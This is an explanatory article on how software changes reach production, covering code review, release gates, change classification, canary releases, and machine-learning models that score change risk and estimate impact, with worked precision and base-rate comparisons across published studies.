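# AI-assisted review in software deployment pipelines with human final authority

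## How a software change reaches production and where approval happens

Organisations that run online services modify their software continually. A change is any modification to code, configuration or infrastructure intended for production, the live system. Most changes go unnoticed, but some cause a production incident, an unplanned interruption or loss of quality in the service. At Google, most incidents begin with a release of new software or configuration, according to the company's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how it tries out new versions.

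Organisations check changes before release, and many now use software for part of this work. A program may estimate how likely a change is to fail, identify the services it can affect, or read the code for errors. Where a person keeps final authority, the change cannot take effect unless that person approves it. The effect of that decision depends on the stage of the pipeline at which they make it.

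Suppose a payment service asks the customer's bank to approve each purchase and waits up to ten seconds for an answer. An engineer wants to cut this timeout to three seconds so that shoppers spend less time on a frozen page when a bank is slow. The edit changes one number in one file, but if the number is too low, the service will give up on purchases that the bank was about to approve.

### Code review and merge

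The engineer edits a copy of the code and submits the difference between old and new. This submission is called a diff at Meta and a pull request on the code-hosting site GitHub. Submitting it starts a code review, in which someone other than the author examines the proposed change. Reviewers look for defects, but they also improve the code and spread knowledge of it through the team (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*). Code review developed as a lighter alternative to code inspection, which has structured meetings and defined roles.

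Google describes its review process in a book on software engineering. The author uploads a snapshot of the change, deals with any automated comments, and sends it to one or more reviewers. The reviewers comment and the author revises until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me", meaning that the code does what the author claims and another engineer can understand it. Google also requires approval from an owner of that part of the codebase, who judges whether the change belongs there, and from someone with a company qualification in the programming language, who judges style and consistency. One reviewer often gives all three approvals. An author who is an owner and holds the qualification needs only a "looks good to me" from someone else.

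A colleague reviewing the timeout might ask why it is three seconds and not five, or whether the service retries after timing out, which could charge the customer twice. If the answers are poor, the colleague can block the change by withholding approval.

Machine analysis can also run at this stage, before any colleague has opened the pull request. Some tools examine only the code, while others try to assess the change against the system it will enter. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has an agent that reviews release readiness before merge. A walkthrough on AWS re:Post, the company's community site, describes it as a way to catch changes that pass every check but still break production because the test environment no longer matches it.

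Once the change is approved, the author merges it, which adds it to the shared codebase from which the team builds its releases. Under deferred review, however, a person examines the change only after it has been merged.

### Automated tests

Many teams run quick tests on the pull request and slower ones after the merge. Clare Liguori, an AWS engineer, described what happens after the merge at AWS in a 2020 article that AWS (2021) attached to its comments to NIST, the US standards agency. The merge starts a pipeline, an automated sequence of steps that carries the change to production. It first compiles the code and runs unit tests, which typically run the code against simulated versions of the systems it depends on. A unit test for the timeout could simulate a bank that responds after four seconds and check that the service times out cleanly. The pipeline then installs the new version in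 a series of pre-production environments, where integration tests call real systems. The last environment copies production as closely as possible, including its monitoring and alarms.

AWS sends changes to settings, such as timeouts, through a separate configuration pipeline with the same safeguards as the code pipeline, since a bad setting can harm customers just as bad code can. In either pipeline, a failed test blocks the change without anyone having to make a decision.

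### Release approval, and how it differs from code review

Code review and tests address whether a change is sound. Someone may still have to give release approval, which is the decision to put the change live on a particular system at a particular time. That decision depends on information outside the code, such as what else the organisation plans to release that day, whether the right engineers will be at work, and how the team will undo the change if something goes wrong.

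Many organisations use a change ticket, or change request, which is a formal proposal to alter a live product or system. Stanford's *High Level Process Flow by Change Type* treats the ticket as the boundary between development and production. The university's tickets record the risks, timing, approvals and implementation plan, and later the verification that the change worked.

A pipeline can also open the ticket itself. *Accelerating your DevOps change process*, from the ticket-management software company ServiceNow, describes a pipeline that creates a ticket when it reaches a controlled step, links the code edits, test results and security findings to it, and pauses. Approval lets the pipeline continue, and rejection ends the run. By default a person decides, but customers can switch on a policy that automatically approves some tickets, rejects others and sends the rest to a person. The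 condition for automatic approval can be very simple. For example, a demonstration policy in the product approves a change if no tests failed. Customers can also choose a "change receipt", a ticket that records the change without pausing the pipeline for a person to approve or reject it.

The ticket is a natural place for machine analysis, because the approver usually did not write the code and needs a summary of its risks. According to its product literature, ServiceNow offers a machine-learning prediction of risk alongside its rule-based assessment.

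A pause like this is a release gate, a point in the pipeline that a change cannot pass until it meets stated conditions. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes a gate for which a team names up to six people or groups as reviewers, only one of which needs to approve. A reviewer can approve and deploy the change or reject it, and a rejection makes the whole run fail. The team can bar whoever started a deployment from approving it. That setting supports separation of duties, the rule that whoever writes a change may not approve or release it. Outside systems can also supply automated approvals at the same gate. Administrators can bypass the gate unless the team has removed that power, which matters if the gate is meant to guarantee a human decision.

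Some companies have deliberately combined code review and release approval into one step, which is partly why the two are easy to confuse. At AWS the code review is the last time an engineer approves a change, and everything after the merge is automatic. Reviewers there have to judge the safety of the release along with the code, and some teams give them a checklist with items such as whether existing monitoring will cover the change and whether the team can easily reverse it. Google Cloud's DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) survey programme recommends a similar arrangement, in which peer review during development, with the approval recorded in the development platform, satisfies the requirement that someone other than the author approve each change. The traditional alternative is a second approval from a senior manager or a board outside the team.

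When an organisation states that a person approves every change, it may mean that a colleague reviews the change itself or that a manager authorises its release. If the change is to a timeout, for example, the colleague has seen the new value but may not know what else will be happening in production that day. The manager knows what else is scheduled but may never have looked at the value.

### Types of change and the change advisory board

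How much approval the timeout change needs depends on how the organisation classifies it. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, distinguishes standard, normal and emergency changes, and many organisations also have a separate category for major ones. The table's definitions come from the glossary of *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British financial regulator. The approvals come from ServiceNow's *Change types* and, for major changes, from the FCA.

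| Type | Meaning | Approval before the change goes live |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Low risk, fairly common, follows a set procedure | None for the individual change, because the organisation has authorised the procedure in advance |
| Normal | Must follow the complete process | Peer or technical approval, then change management and the change advisory board |
| Major | High risk or high impact | Usually management and the change advisory board |
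| Emergency | Must happen as soon as possible, for example to end an incident or close a security hole | The board's approval group, without peer review |

The change advisory board is a group of technical and business representatives that assesses, prioritises, authorises and schedules proposed changes, usually the larger ones. For the timeout, they might ask whether another team plans to alter the same service that week, or whether customer support knows what to tell shoppers. Some organisations have narrowed the board's job. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a guide from an American university, follows the current edition of ITIL in letting a designated "change authority" decide, which can mean peer review or automated testing, while the board advises on high-impact changes. DORA would also leave detailed code review to engineers and automation, and have the board coordinate between teams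 and make business decisions, such as how much risk to accept for an earlier launch.

Organisations classify changes differently. Metro State's *Change Management* counts a major change as the riskiest grade of normal change. GitLab, which runs a code-hosting service, instead grades changes to its live systems by criticality. Under GitLab's *Change Management*, changes at the highest of four levels need approval from the infrastructure department's leadership and the engineer on call, while changes at the lowest level need no approval. The process doesn't cover ordinary deployments of the application. A change to a timeout in GitLab's application code could therefore get quite different scrutiny from a change to a timeout in its infrastructure configuration, even if the two timeouts did the same thing.

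Organizations differ most in how they handle emergency changes. Stanford records an emergency change after making it, so the ticket cannot serve as an approval gate. AWS keeps an urgent change in the normal pipeline and shortens the waiting times only after very experienced engineers have examined the code, the urgency and the risk.

For a standard change, a person approves a template once, and nobody has to review the individual changes made from it. Classification therefore determines whether a person examines a particular change at all. A machine's risk estimate has the most influence when an organisation lets it determine the class.

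### Canary release, rollout and rollback

Once the timeout change is approved, a careful team tries it on a small part of the service before installing it everywhere. In this canary release, the new version runs for a limited time on that part, the canary, while the rest continues on the old version as the control. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20 per cent of its requests. If the canary receives 5 per cent of the traffic, 1 per cent of all requests fail (0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01), compared with 20 per cent in a full release.

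Teams use canaries even after thorough testing because test environments never match production exactly. For example, real banks may take longer to respond on the last Saturday before Christmas than the banks in a test, which may all respond within a second. Google's engineers warn that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs in the middle of the night could miss the fault that a short timeout causes.

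Software compares the canary's error rate with the control's. If the difference is too large, the system pauses the release and reverses it, or calls a person to investigate. Someone has to set the allowed difference in advance, and a smaller limit catches more bad releases but also stops more good ones.

If the canary looks healthy, the full rollout begins. AWS first sends a new version to a single machine or a similarly small unit, which typically handles at most a tenth of the requests in its area. It then sends the version to groups of regions in waves of increasing size. A typical pipeline waits at least an hour after each single-machine stage and at least twelve hours after the first regional wave, because some faults take time to appear. A change usually reaches every region in four or five working days.

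A rollback returns the system to the earlier version. At AWS, it starts automatically, without human approval, when alarms report too many faults or slow responses during a deployment. It is often under way before the on-call engineer has begun to look. For the payment service, a rollback would restore the ten-second timeout but would not recover the purchases that had already failed, so it cannot fully replace rejecting a change before release.

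### Code freezes

A code freeze is a period in which an organisation blocks changes to protect the live service, often because few engineers are available. At GitLab, a soft freeze stops the riskier infrastructure changes but lets most application releases continue. A hard freeze stops everything except work on serious incidents, which needs approval from the incident manager and the engineer on call. Similarly, AWS pipelines do not start deployments at night, at weekends or on office holidays, when help is slower to arrive.

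Freezes also create problems. The British Ministry of Justice's *Avoid code freezes* advises its teams against them in most cases. Engineers may rush out unfinished work before the freeze, and a large batch of changes builds up for release afterwards, with interactions that nobody has had time to understand. If exceptions need one named person's signature, that person may be hard to reach during an incident.

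### Why organisations added machine analysis

Human approval at every step requires that people have time to review each change. The financial firms in the FCA's review each put an average of 35,000 changes into production in 2019, or nearly a hundred a day, before AI tools wrote much code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output of merged pull requests with AI, the number of pull requests per reviewer also roughly doubled. Newman and colleagues describe the same pressure across the industry, where AI-assisted authors produce pull requests faster than people can review them.

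DORA recommends ongoing analysis that flags high-risk changes early, so that people can examine them more closely. If every change goes through the same process, reviewers spend their attention on harmless changes and have too little left for those that need it.

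## Predicting whether a change will cause a failure

A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause a production incident. To build the model, an organisation labels each past change in its records as having caused an incident or not. A training program then searches for patterns that separate the two groups, such as the size of the edit, the history of the file or the wording of the code. When an engineer submits a new change, the model applies those patterns and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. The organisation sets a threshold, and the model flags every change that scores above it.

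The model only estimates how closely an edit resembles past edits that caused incidents. It does not test the change itself, so in the payment timeout example it cannot determine whether banks answer within three seconds. A one-line edit to a file with no past incidents may therefore get a low risk score even if the new timeout is far too short.

### Linking changes to incidents

The labels come from incident records, and some companies keep good ones. Experts at Meta review every serious incident and identify the trigger, which is often a particular diff, according to Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*. Amazon requires a report after an incident in which engineers document the root cause and link to the commits responsible, as Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*. (A commit is a set of edits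 that the codebase records as one unit.)

Elsewhere, records often don't link an incident to the change that caused it. *On the Difficulty of Identifying Incident-Inducing Changes* (Kapel, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem at ING, a Dutch bank where more than 15,000 developers release thousands of changes a month. Only a few incident tickets name the change responsible, because engineers are under pressure to restore the service before doing the paperwork. Of 91,000 changes closed over half a year, about 1 per cent had caused an incident during implementation and 95 per cent were closed as successful, though a change closed as successful can still cause an incident later. The researchers tried to recover the missing links automatically, using methods first developed at IBM. The methods performed worse in practice than on historical data. When the bank's engineers checked links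 proposed for unlabelled changes, more of them were false.

Even a careful investigator may be unable to say which change caused a failure. Suppose an engineer shortens the payment timeout in August, and in November another team makes the service retry any purchase that times out. In December the banks respond slowly, and the service charges some customers twice. The double charges required both changes, but the training data needs a yes or no for each. The August change would also have been labeled safe until December. The newest changes in any dataset have had the least time for faults to appear, so their labels are the least reliable. Changes that reviewers reject are never deployed, so the records cannot show whether the reviewers were right.

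Wrong labels distort a model's testing as well as its training. If the model flags a change with a fault that nobody has discovered yet, the test counts the flag as a false alarm.

Researchers studying open-source software usually have no incident records. Instead, they find a change that fixed a bug and trace the repaired lines back to the earlier change that last edited them. This method can identify the wrong change, for example when the fix also tidied up unrelated lines, and it finds nothing when the fix only added a missing check. It also labels changes by whether they introduced a defect, meaning an error in the code, and many defects never interrupt a service.

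### From defective files to risky changes

The first defect prediction models flagged files that were likely to contain errors. A developer then had to search the whole file, perhaps a year after the edit that introduced the errors. In 2000, Audris Mockus and David Weiss instead estimated the risk of changes to the software of a large telephone switch, using measures such as how many files and subsystems a change touched. Each prediction covered a whole request, which could contain many edits.

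In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (2013), Kamei, Shihab and colleagues applied this kind of prediction to individual changes. They called it "just-in-time" because the developer gets the warning while the edit is still fresh in mind. The study covered more than 250,000 changes in eleven projects, five of them commercial. It used 14 measures, which described how widely a change was spread, its size, whether it fixed a bug, the history of the files, and the author's experience. One measure of spread is entropy. A change that edits 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files scores 1.46, close to the maximum of 1.58 for an even split, and a change to a single file scores zero.

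On average, these models classified 68 per cent of changes correctly and flagged 64 per cent of the defect-inducing ones, a measure called recall. Reviewers who followed the model's priorities could find 35 per cent of the defect-inducing changes with 20 per cent of the effort of inspecting everything, measured by the amount of modified code. Kamei and colleagues also warned that precision, the share of flagged changes that actually induce defects, drops dramatically as defect-inducing changes become rarer. This warning matters even more for production incidents, which are much rarer than defects.

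### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Meta's Diff Risk Score predicts whether a code change, or diff, will cause a serious incident. It began as a logistic regression, which multiplies each measure by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Meta's engineers chose about a dozen measures from nearly 100 candidates. The chosen measures included the number of files in the diff, whether the file or its folder had been involved in an earlier incident, whether the code belonged to a critical service, and how many diffs the author had merged before.

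A regression of this kind does not take the code itself as input. A diff that only adds comments to a file can never cause an incident, but the model may flag it because an earlier diff to the same file caused one. Abreu and colleagues therefore tried language models, and the best one worked as follows.

1. They started from a version of Code Llama, Meta's language model for code, with 13 billion parameters. They trained it further on Meta's own code and on past diffs, so that it learned what edits at the company look like. They named the result iDiffLlama.
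2. They prepared labelled examples. Each contained the title of a past diff, the author's test plan and the edited code, followed by a special marker and then a "1" if the diff had caused a serious incident or a "0" if it had not.
3. They fine-tuned the model, which means that they trained it further on these examples, to produce the correct digit. Only 0.23 per cent of the training diffs had caused an incident, so they resampled the data to give five harmless diffs for each harmful one. Otherwise the model could have done well by answering "0" every time.
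4. For a new diff they left out the digit and read the probabilities that the model gave to "0" and "1" as the next piece of text. The probability of "1" is the risk score.

The researchers rejected the alternative of asking the model to write out a score, because a model has no fixed scale of risk and may score similar diffs quite differently. The probability is graded, so Meta can use it to rank diffs, but it isn't the literal chance of failure because the resampled training data made incidents look far more common than they are.

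The 2024 test used about 181,000 diffs from July to early October 2023, all later than the training data. They caused 305 serious incidents, a base rate (the share of all changes that cause an incident) of 0.17 per cent. The table gives the percentage of those incidents that came from the diffs each model ranked riskiest. Its three columns match the levels at which Meta holds diffs back at weekends, in periods of medium sensitivity and in periods of high sensitivity.

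| Model | Riskiest 5% of diffs | Riskiest 10% | Riskiest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 18.7 | 27.9 | 84.6 |
| StarBERT, an older type of language model | 11.5 | 23.6 | 68.9 |
| iDiffLlama, 13 billion parameters, without fine-tuning on incidents | 12.1 | 22.6 | 75.7 |
| iCodeLlama, 34 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 23.6 | 35.7 | 83.0 |
| iDiffLlama, 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 26.2 | 42.3 | 88.5 |

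Holding back 5, 10 and 50 per cent of diffs at random would catch about the same percentages of incidents, so every model beat chance. The regression beat all the language models that had not been fine-tuned on incidents. iDiffLlama also beat a model more than twice its size that had been trained on Meta's code but not on Meta's diffs. iDiffLlama's advantage over the regression was largest when Meta held back few diffs and almost disappeared at 50 per cent. In a second part of the company, which had 160 incidents, iDiffLlama caught 39.4 per cent of them in the riskiest tenth of diffs, and the regression there caught 26.3 per cent.

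These percentages can make the model sound more exact than it is. Of the roughly 9,050 diffs in the riskiest 5 per cent, about 80 caused an incident, so more than 99 in every 100 were harmless.

Meta has since moved the score to newer Llama models, and in 2025 it counted 19 uses for its risk tools. It has separate models for configuration changes, which it said in 2025 were further from being used in production. Those models would assess a change like the payment timeout if the setting is in a configuration file.

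### Explaining a score

An engineer whose diff gets a high score will want to know which part to check. A regression helps somewhat because its weights show which measures raised the score, but a language model returns only a number. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, tried to make Meta's score more useful by highlighting parts of the diff.

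Their method uses attention weights, which determine how much a language model draws on each piece of the input. The model already computes these weights to produce its answer. The researchers averaged the weights in the last layer and combined them by line, file and hunk (a block of neighbouring edits that the review tool displays together). The tool then highlights the hunks with the most weight.

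To test the highlighting, Liu and colleagues asked engineers to mark the lines that had caused real outages. The two top hunks included at least one of those lines in 53.85 per cent of the diffs, and a reviewer had to read 26.28 per cent of the changed lines on average. Highlighting three whole files raised the hit rate to 92.3 per cent, but the reviewer then had to read 78.6 per cent of the diff. They do not give the number of diffs. The percentages would fit a set of only 26 (14 out of 26 is 53.85 per cent), in which case a few more diffs could change them a lot. They also did not compare the method with a simpler rule, such as highlighting the two largest hunks.

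Of 55 responses from early users, 48 were negative. Engineers complained that the tool highlighted test files, automatically generated code and boilerplate. The respondents chose to comment, so they may not be typical, and the researchers treat the responses as a list of faults to fix. Attention also doesn't show whether a passage raised or lowered the predicted risk, so a highlighted passage may be the part that made the model treat the diff as safe.

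### The Prime Video study

Amazon's Prime Video blocks all deployments during big live sports events, although only about 5 per cent of commits cause incidents. Kurup and colleagues wanted a model that could pick out the risky commits for a person to review, so that the rest could go ahead. They used only information from the change and the code it touches, because data about the commit's author raises privacy concerns and a new project has no history to learn from.

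The researchers began with 377 incident reports that blamed a change. Because teams write these reports in different formats, they used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model from Anthropic, to extract the references to code. Experts checked all the links from 2024, and the researchers kept only high-confidence links. The final dataset had 2,980 commits, 149 of them risky.

Each commit is described by 28 features in three groups:

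- Code-level features describe the structure of the code, such as its length, the number of functions, how deeply it nests one condition inside another, and how many different paths a program can take through it.
- Change-level features measure the extent of the edit, such as lines added and deleted and the number of files touched.
- Qualitative features record the purpose of the change, such as fixing a fault or adapting to a new requirement, and count violations of coding style.

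Claude Sonnet 3.7 also extracted the numerical features, so the team did not have to maintain a separate program for each programming language. Its values did not always match those from conventional scripts, with a correlation of 0.73 on 60 samples.

The researchers then fed the features into XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. For comparison, they prompted Claude to judge the commits directly, giving it the diff, the description, the extracted features, some business context and, in one version, six labelled examples. F1 in the table combines precision and recall into one number, which is high only if both are.

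| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.926 | 0.788 | 0.846 |
| Random forest, which combines independently built trees | 0.811 | 0.830 | 0.815 |
| Logistic regression | 0.116 | 0.199 | 0.145 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted with six examples | 0.157 | 0.779 | 0.261 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, prompted with six examples | 0.137 | 0.615 | 0.216 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 found almost as many of the risky commits as XGBoost did, but it raised more than five false alarms for each correct warning, while XGBoost raised about one false alarm for every twelve correct warnings. Sonnet 4.5 is no longer among the strongest models, and it did better than Sonnet 3.7, so a current model might narrow the gap. But it still would not have been trained on thousands of the company's own labelled commits, as XGBoost was. Meta's language models beat the regression only after fine-tuning on incidents,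 which also suggests that such training matters.

The researchers also removed groups of features to see which ones mattered, a test called an ablation. Without the code-level features, F1 fell from 0.846 to 0.781. Without the change-level features, it barely moved, to 0.848. Code-level features alone reached 0.809, and change-level features alone only 0.565. Kurup and colleagues conclude that complex code is a much better sign of risk than a large edit. The payment timeout's score would therefore depend mostly on the file that contains the number, and hardly at all on only one line having changed.

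The results are impressive, but the model might not perform as well in use. With only 149 risky commits, the number it catches can vary a good deal by chance. The researchers also used ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the commits into ten parts and testing the model on each part after training it on the other nine. The model could therefore learn from later commits and be tested on earlier ones, which is impossible in live use. Commits to the same file could also appear in both the training and the test parts. Since many of the features describe the file as a whole, the model might partly be recognising files that had already caused trouble.

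The model has not yet had a live trial. The team plans to run it in shadow mode during live events, where it would score real changes without affecting them.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Precision depends on how rare incidents are, so one company's figure is hard to apply to another. At Prime Video's base rate of 5 per cent, 500 of every 10,000 changes are risky. With a recall of 0.788, XGBoost catches 394 of them. Its precision is 0.926, so it flags about 425 changes (394 ÷ 0.926), of which about 31 are false alarms. The prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 catches about 390 risky changes but flags about 2,480. If a person spent ten minutes on each flagged change, reviewing XGBoost's list would take about 71 hours and reviewing Claude's about 413.

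The false-alarm rate is the share of safe changes that a model flags. For XGBoost it is about 0.33 per cent (31 out of 9,500), and for Claude it is about 22 per cent. Precision then follows from a formula:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

If only 1.6 per cent of changes were risky, and recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, 10,000 changes would include 160 risky ones and 9,840 safe ones. XGBoost would catch about 126 of the risky changes and raise about 33 false alarms, so its precision would fall to about 0.79. Claude would catch about 125 and raise more than 2,160 false alarms, for a precision of about 0.05. At Meta's base rate of 0.17 per cent, precision would be roughly 0.29 for XGBoost and 0.006 for Claude.

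Both models still tell risky changes from safe ones as well as before, but there are fewer risky changes to find, and the safe ones produce just as many false alarms. In practice, recall and the false-alarm rate may also change. A company with few incidents may already have tests that catch the obvious mistakes, and the remaining risky changes would be harder to spot.

### Walmart, two banks and an open-source tool

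Because very few changes at Walmart cause major production issues, even a fairly good model would flag far more harmless changes than risky ones. *Look before You Leap!* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) describes Walmart's system, which uses XGBoost on the text of the change request, the requester's answers to a questionnaire, the team's record and the requester's own view of the risk. Of the 600,000 change requests in the training data, only 540, or 0.09 per cent, had caused a major production issue. The model's recall was 78.9 per cent, about the same as at Prime Video, and its false-alarm rate was 9.1 per cent. Walmart handled about 60,000 change requests a week. At a base rate of 0.09 per cent, the model would catch about 43 of the 54 risky ones each week and also flag some 5,500 harmless ones.

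Walmart also had to deal with drift, a change over time in the patterns the model relies on. For example, staff avoid risky changes from October to December, and teams merge or alter their procedures. The company retrained the model every month. Between retrainings, software compared each feature's recent distribution with its earlier one, giving more weight to the most important features, and flagged the need for early retraining if the overall difference was too large. The system also sent the changes with the least certain predictions to experts for their opinion.

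Walmart's production team reported 33 per cent fewer major incidents after the system went live, as of the second quarter of 2021. There was no control group, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that changes to software design probably helped. They roughly estimate that the model accounted for about 70 per cent of the savings, based on the past effects of such design changes.

Banks have had more trouble predicting failures. In *Learning from Change*, Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) returned to ING with a year of data covering 175,000 change tickets, 2.4 per cent of which had caused a high-priority incident. They trained three tree-based models on the first eight months, set the thresholds on the next two and tested on the last two. Precision ranged from 0.02 to 0.05, hardly better than picking tickets at random. The AUC, which is the chance that a risky change gets a higher score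 than a safe one, ranged from 0.60 to 0.71, compared with 0.55 for the bank's existing rules and 0.5 for a coin toss.

Kapel and colleagues put more emphasis on a "weighted recall" of up to 0.93, but their formula gives the share of all changes that the model classifies correctly. A model that flagged nothing would get about 0.98, or somewhat less with the extra weight they give to severe incidents. An approver therefore can't use the figure to judge how many dangerous changes the model would catch. The researchers advise against treating the model's score as a yes-or-no signal and suggest using it to choose a small group of changes for closer review.

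Several factors may explain why ING's results are so much weaker than Prime Video's. ING's model used tickets but not the code itself. The bank's incident links are incomplete, as the earlier study found. ING's model also had to predict future outcomes from past data, which Prime Video's model did not have to do.

*SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from Royal Bank of Canada, where staff who request a change fill in a questionnaire about its risk. The questionnaire flagged about 20 per cent of the changes that later caused major incidents. The paper's model flagged 63 per cent, or 22 out of 35, with a precision of 0.55. One of the model's 28 features is a score based on the 100 past changes most similar in meaning and wording. Each of these that caused an incident raises the score, and raises it more if the match was close or the incident severe.

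The precision of 0.55 is due in large part to the high proportion of risky changes in the test. The bank had only about 183 changes that had caused major incidents in five and a half years, and the researchers added roughly four harmless changes for each of them. A large bank handles hundreds of thousands of changes a year, so the proportion of risky changes in practice must be far lower. The model flagged 18 of the 168 harmless changes in the test, or about 11 per cent. At that rate, if one change in a thousand were risky, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because some of the changes counted as harmless had caused minor incidents and were probably harder to distinguish from the risky ones.

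Teams without a research department can try DRS-OSS, an open-source tool that posts a risk label and a confidence figure on GitHub pull requests. Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus (2025) present it in *DRS-OSS*, and the last two also worked on Meta's score. The tool uses an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, which its makers trained on the earliest 80 per cent of 106,674 commits to 14 Apache Software Foundation projects. The labels in the training and test data mark bugs, not incidents. In a test on the latest 10 per cent of commits, the model had a precision of 0.491 and a recall of 0.84, and the 30 per cent it rated riskiest contained 86.4 per cent of the buggy ones. Llama may have seen some of this public code in its original training, which would inflate the results.

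The next table compares the systems at a common base rate of 1.6 per cent. The last column comes from the formula above. It leaves out ING, which has no ordinary recall figure.

| System | Recall | False-alarm rate | Base rate in its data | Precision at that rate | Precision at 1.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, Kurup and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.3% | 5% | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kurup and colleagues | 0.78 | 22% | 5% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
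| Walmart, Gupta and colleagues | 0.79 | 9% | 0.09% | 0.008 | 0.12 |
| Royal Bank of Canada, Arulpragasam and colleagues | 0.63 | 11% | 17% | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| DRS-OSS, Sayedsalehi and colleagues | 0.84 | 21% | 19% | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| Meta's iDiffLlama, riskiest 10%, Abreu and colleagues | 0.42 | 10% | 0.17% | 0.007 | 0.06 |

The comparison is rough because the systems predict different things and use different thresholds. Prime Video's XGBoost scores far higher than the other systems, which may be partly because it was tested with cross-validation. The same method, also cross-validated on Apache data, had a recall of 0.875 and a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent. DRS-OSS, which had to use earlier commits to make predictions about later ones, had a slightly lower recall on Apache data and about ten times the false-alarm rate. The two tests used different samples of commits, so the testing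 method may not explain the whole difference. Rerunning the Prime Video study with the commits in date order would help show how much the testing method matters, and Kurup and colleagues list such a test as future work.

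## Estimating what a change will affect and what it will cost

A risk score estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident, but not how bad the incident would be. Replacing the security certificate on a company's login service is routine and almost always works, but if it goes wrong, nobody can log in to anything. A new layout for the returns page may be much more likely to contain a fault, but that fault would only annoy a few customers. Impact assessment means finding out which services, data and users a change can affect. The law requires some regulated firms to do it. An organisation can combine it with the risk score to decide which changes a person should review.

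For the payment timeout, an approver would want to know which parts of the business take payments through the service and what each does when a payment times out.

### Links in code and between services

Within a single program, engineers can trace a change's effects with a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. Static analysis software builds this map by reading the code without running it. If function A calls function B, a change to B may affect A, so impact mostly spreads from the changed code to the code that depends on it. For a change to the timeout setting, the software would find every function that reads it, then the functions that call those.

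In *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026) examined 263 bug-fixing commits from 22 open-source Java projects. They labelled each edited piece of code by hand as part of the original fix, a consequence of the fix, or unrelated, then gave a tool the original fixes and tested whether it could identify the consequences. Using direct links in the code, the tool found 23.5 per cent of the consequences (recall), and 15.8 per cent of the code it flagged was actually a consequence (precision).

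The test may understate a tool's accuracy because it counts code as affected only if the developers had to edit it too. If a tool flags a function that calls the edited code and keeps working, that counts as a false alarm, even though an approver might want to know about it. The test also makes tools look more accurate than they would be in daily use, because the researchers left out 117 commits that lacked either a fix or a consequence. In practice, a tool would often be run on changes with no consequences, and anything it listed for them would be wrong. People also disagree about what a change affects. Three experienced labellers reviewed the same 100 commits, and their lists of consequences overlapped by only 51 per cent on average.

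Large systems consist of many services that call each other over a network, and the call graph of one program doesn't extend to the others. Engineers can map these links from live traffic, either by modifying each service to record the requests passing through it or by watching the network, which works even for old or bought-in software that nobody can modify. Landau, Blanken and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through NAT with Ripple*, tested four network-watching tools, including their own, Ripple, on three demonstration applications.

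On a simple network, the best tools found every link in two of the applications. In the third, no tool found more than 79 per cent, partly because some services exchanged no traffic during the test. Many real networks rewrite message addresses in transit, which hides the service at the other end. When this happened outside the servers that the tools could inspect, two tools found no links. Another found at most 19 per cent, and most of the links it reported were wrong. Ripple, which adds its own identifier to the traffic, still found 71 to 100 per cent.

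These tools can only find links that are used while they are monitoring the system. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) describes a tool that found all 20 services in a test system from three minutes of traffic. But the researchers had built the system themselves and sent every service a steady stream of requests. They have no evidence about links that real systems rarely use, such as those used by a monthly job.

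### Configuration databases and missing links

Many organisations also keep a configuration management database, which records their servers, applications and other assets, and the dependencies between them. An approver can look up the system about to change and get a list of everything that relies on it.

Software can turn such a list into a single number. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) does this for automated repairs, and the same sum would work for a planned change:

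B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a)

Here B(a) is the "blast radius" of action a. The sum covers every service s within a set number of links of the one the action targets. The weight w(s) reflects how much traffic the service carries, and p(s | a) is the probability that the action affects it. The system then labels the result low, medium or high, using cut-offs from 50 past incidents.

Suppose the three-second timeout is too short. In the table, the weight is the number of customers who use each service in a month, and the probability is the chance that a given customer then has a problem. All the figures are invented.

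| Service | How it depends on the payment service | Customers | Chance of trouble | Customers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Calls it directly | 40,000 | 10% | 4,000 |
| Gift-card shop | Calls it directly | 5,000 | 10% | 500 |
| Delivery booking | Needs a completed checkout | 30,000 | 5% | 1,500 |
| **Total in the database** | | | | **6,000** |
| Subscription renewals | Calls it directly, but nobody recorded the link | 200,000 | 50% | 100,000 |
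| **True total** | | | | **106,000** |

The renewal service charges all its customers in one batch on the first night of the month, when the banks respond slowly. It picks a payment service for each customer while it runs, based on the customer's country, so its link to the payment service doesn't appear in its settings, and nobody thought to register it. The approver sees an estimate of 6,000 affected customers, but the true figure is almost 18 times as high. If another service locks the account of anyone whose renewal fails, that service will also be missing from the list of affected services, because the only path to it runs through the missing link. A tool that watched the network in the middle of the month would not have found the link either.

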